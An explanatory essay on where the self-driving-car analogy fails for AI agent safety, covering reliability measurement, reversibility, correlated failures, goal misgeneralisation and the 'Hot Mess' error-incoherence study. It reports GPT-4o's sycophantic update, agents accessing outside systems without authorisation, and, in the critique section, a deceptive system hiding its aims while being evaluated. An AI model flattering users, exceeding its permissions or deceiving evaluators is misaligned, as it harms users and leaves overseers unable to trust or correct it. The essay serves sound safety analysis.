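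The September guidelines also cover only training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that compares AI safety cases with those in older industries, describes a safety case as an argument that runs from development until after deployment. For the agent that deletes old records, most of that argument would concern its permissions, the backups and the people who approve its actions. The model's developer controls few of these, so the company that deploys the agent would have to make much of the case itself.

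## Where does the comparison with self-driving cars break down?

A company that writes a safety case for an AI agent has to show how often the agent fails and argue that this rate is low enough. Car companies can compare their crashes per mile with a human benchmark, but most AI uses have no standard unit like the mile, no record of failures like police reports, and no human benchmark.

Self-driving cars have shown that a system can work nearly all the time and still be too unreliable to deploy. Some uses of general-purpose AI require less reliability than driving does, and others require more.

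### No miles and no benchmark

Even an AI developer sees little of what its customers' agents do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) and used its model Claude to rate each one for risk. But it could not reliably link the calls that made up one task, tell whether a financial trade had gone through, or see whether a person checked the result. It therefore had no failure rate per task to compare with a self-driving car's crash rate per mile.

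The law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers have stopped covering AI risks or raised their prices, partly because the losses are hard to model. By contrast, Swiss Re could compare Waymo's record with a large body of claims from human drivers.

Some uses of AI have a human baseline. A company that uses an AI agent to handle refund requests can compare the agent's mistakes with those of the staff who used to do the job. But many uses are too new to have a baseline, or nobody counted the human errors. For these uses, the driving comparison understates how hard it is to measure reliability. Waymo needed many millions of miles to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even with good records. Without such records, an AI developer may be unable to tell whether its product has reached a reliability threshold.

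### A domain without a map

A robotaxi company chooses its streets before it carries passengers, whereas users decide what to do with a general-purpose model. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The rarer uses included moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory, retrieving patients' medical records and responding to fires, though some of these may have been simulations. A general model therefore has a long tail of uses as well as a long tail of situations within each use, and each use would need its own tests.

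Limiting an agent to certain tools solves only part of the problem, because a tool's effect also depends on the instruction it receives. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools by how far a person can reverse their effects, and put 62 percent in the safest class, which includes tools that only read data. But a database query that begins with SELECT, which normally just reads data, can call a function that changes it. A list of permitted tools therefore restricts an agent less than a map of permitted streets restricts a car, and success with those tools is weaker evidence about how the agent will do on its next task.

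### Stopping halfway

A car in trouble can usually pull over, and a chatbot can decline to answer, but an agent halfway through a task may have no safe way to stop. Suppose it is paying 400 suppliers and stops after 200. If someone restarts the task from the beginning, the first 200 suppliers get paid twice, but if nobody restarts it, the other 200 go unpaid.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context (the information it is working from) and the changes it has made in the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the changes. Rewinding one without the other is risky. For example, an agent whose context no longer mentions a payment it has made may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the computing environment together, and keeps a record of the failed attempt for the agent to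 use in its next attempt.

Another method, from database research of the 1980s, pairs each step with a compensating step, such as a refund for a payment, and runs the compensating steps in reverse order if the task fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems built on similar ideas, and objects that people can audit the systems' rollbacks only after they happen. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other data over time, found that the systems it reviewed can increasingly detect that something has gone wrong but much less often undo the consequences.

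Agents have one advantage over cars in that they can usually wait. A car approaching a pedestrian has to act within seconds, while an agent about to delete a database can pause for an hour with little harm. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. The comparison with driving is therefore too pessimistic about an agent that has not yet taken a risky step, though it becomes too optimistic once the agent has taken several.

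### Mistakes that people can undo

The best reason for accepting lower reliability from many AI systems than from cars is that the systems' mistakes can often be undone, unlike a fatal crash. A programmer, for example, can discard bad code in seconds. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The average needs some care, since it comes from Claude's own ratings and from a sample dominated by software work. Even at 0.8 percent, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight irreversible ones. And an action that looks reversible may not be. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

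- Someone has a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the changed version or acted on it.

A backup meets only the first. In one of their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased both the agent's edit and a later edit by someone else. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped. In another experiment, removing a database table that the agent had created made the database look just as it had at the start, but also deleted a row added since.

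These tests were small and used made-up data, and the classification is unsettled. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to reverse than labeled. Still, the principle is sound. The lesson from driving is too strong for actions that meet all three conditions, but a company should check that an action meets them before relaxing its standards.

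### One error, many copies

A crash usually harms only the people nearby. Most AI errors do less damage, but a popular model can repeat the same error for many people at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company started to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), but that could not undo the advice users had already received. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have received the faulty version.

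Copies that fail together are harder to plan for than copies that fail separately, even at the same average rate. Suppose an insurer with $50 million in reserve covers 100 companies, each using an agent with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $10 million loss. Either way, the average is one loss a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer runs short only when six or more companies have losses in the same year, which happens about once in 1,900 years. If all 100 agents run on one model and always fail together, the insurer owes $1 billion about one year in 100 and nothing in the other years.

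According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a shared fault. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overstated and point out that AIUC, a company involved in the debate, would profit from demand for specialist AI cover.

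Real failures fall somewhere between the two extremes. If the errors of every pair among *N* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, a thousand copies would be worth only about 1.5. Asking more copies of a model to check its work therefore adds little protection against the errors they share.

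Switching to another company's model may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. That range probably exaggerates the problem, because the study defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50 percent would have almost perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models.

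Robotaxis share software too, as the San Francisco power cut showed, but a fleet of 3,000 cars limits how far one fault can spread. Shared software also lets a developer correct every copy at once, as OpenAI did in its quick reversal, which nobody can do for human drivers. On balance, the comparison with driving understates the danger of shared faults, because some errors do their harm before anyone notices them.

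### Competence at the wrong thing

Uber's software failed because it did not correctly predict where Elaine Herzberg was going. Much of the concern about advanced AI is instead about a system that understands its surroundings and competently pursues the wrong aim. Making such a system more reliable might only make it better at pursuing that aim.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of failure in a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level and was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far right, past enemies and obstacles. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Running right had earned the same reward in training as going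 for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. To distinguish it from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path *τ* through a level. One explanation treats the path as the pursuit of some reward, and the other as the output of a routine that has no goal. If the agent earns little of the intended reward, but on average

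*p*(*τ* | pursuing a goal) > *p*(*τ* | no goal)

then it counts as misgeneralisation. A car that swerves at random in snow would fail this test. A car that drove smoothly and safely to the wrong city would pass it.

The two problems can need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them. Better predictions make the agent safer if poor predictions were the problem, but if the scoring is wrong, they help it reach a bad outcome more efficiently. Langosco and colleagues add that incompetence causes only accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results.

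But the contrast with driving is only partial, because the coin in an unusual place was also an edge case missing from the training data. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tried a more systematic remedy. It concentrated training on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, rather than maximising the average score, which gives rare levels little weight. This made agents in simple grid worlds more likely to learn the intended goal, though the method did not always find the ideal strategy.

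Self-driving cars can also do the wrong thing competently. Waymo's cars usually detected the stopped school buses but drove on under the rule about priority vehicles. Engineers had written that rule, so they could find it and change it. In CoinRun, nobody had chosen the goal of running right, and the agent's perfect record in training didn't reveal that goal. CoinRun is a small game, though, and it doesn't show how often large models learn the wrong goals.

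### Will harder tasks bring accidents or wrong aims?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave AI models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 14, and another answers 6 or 14 equally often. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the right on level after level, would score close to 0.

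The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on a single question, a model's errors were less consistent when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although its accuracy was about the same.

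The results for larger models were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, the bigger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions consistency stayed flat or fell slightly as size increased. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, driving is a better guide to AI risk than the previous objection suggests. Inconsistent errors are also easier to contain, because copies of the same model will tend to make them at different times. Averaging several answers removes much of the variance, but an agent can't do this with one-time actions such as sending a payment.

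The critic RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure describes the mix of errors and not their size. A very capable model could make hardly any mistakes, nearly all of them random, and score as highly incoherent, but that score would not make it harmless. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the study. He says the study was always about what failures look like when they occur, and that two of its three comparisons of more and less intelligent systems linked intelligence to incoherence. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the two comparisons was a survey of people's opinions and the other used small models trained on a toy mathematical problem.

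The finding about longer reasoning is firmer, but its cause is unclear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible, whichever model produces it. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that models often lose track of safety information they received much earlier. Researchers could test this by repeating the information just before the model decides. If that reduced failures, it could also be a simple remedy.

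RobertM's most important objection is that a system that hides its aims could seem friendly, and its errors could look incoherent, for as long as researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein thinks a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. The study can't settle this, because it measures errors only on tasks with a known right answer. It is good evidence about how mid-2025 models failed on long tasks, but weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would pursue a wrong aim.

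Hägele and colleagues also take wrong aims seriously. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting bias will account for most of the remaining error as models improve, because greater capability reduces the other kinds of error. More reliable models would then pursue the wrong target more consistently. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed outside systems without authorisation. Average reliability does not capture such failures, because an agent can complete its task and still do something that nobody allowed.
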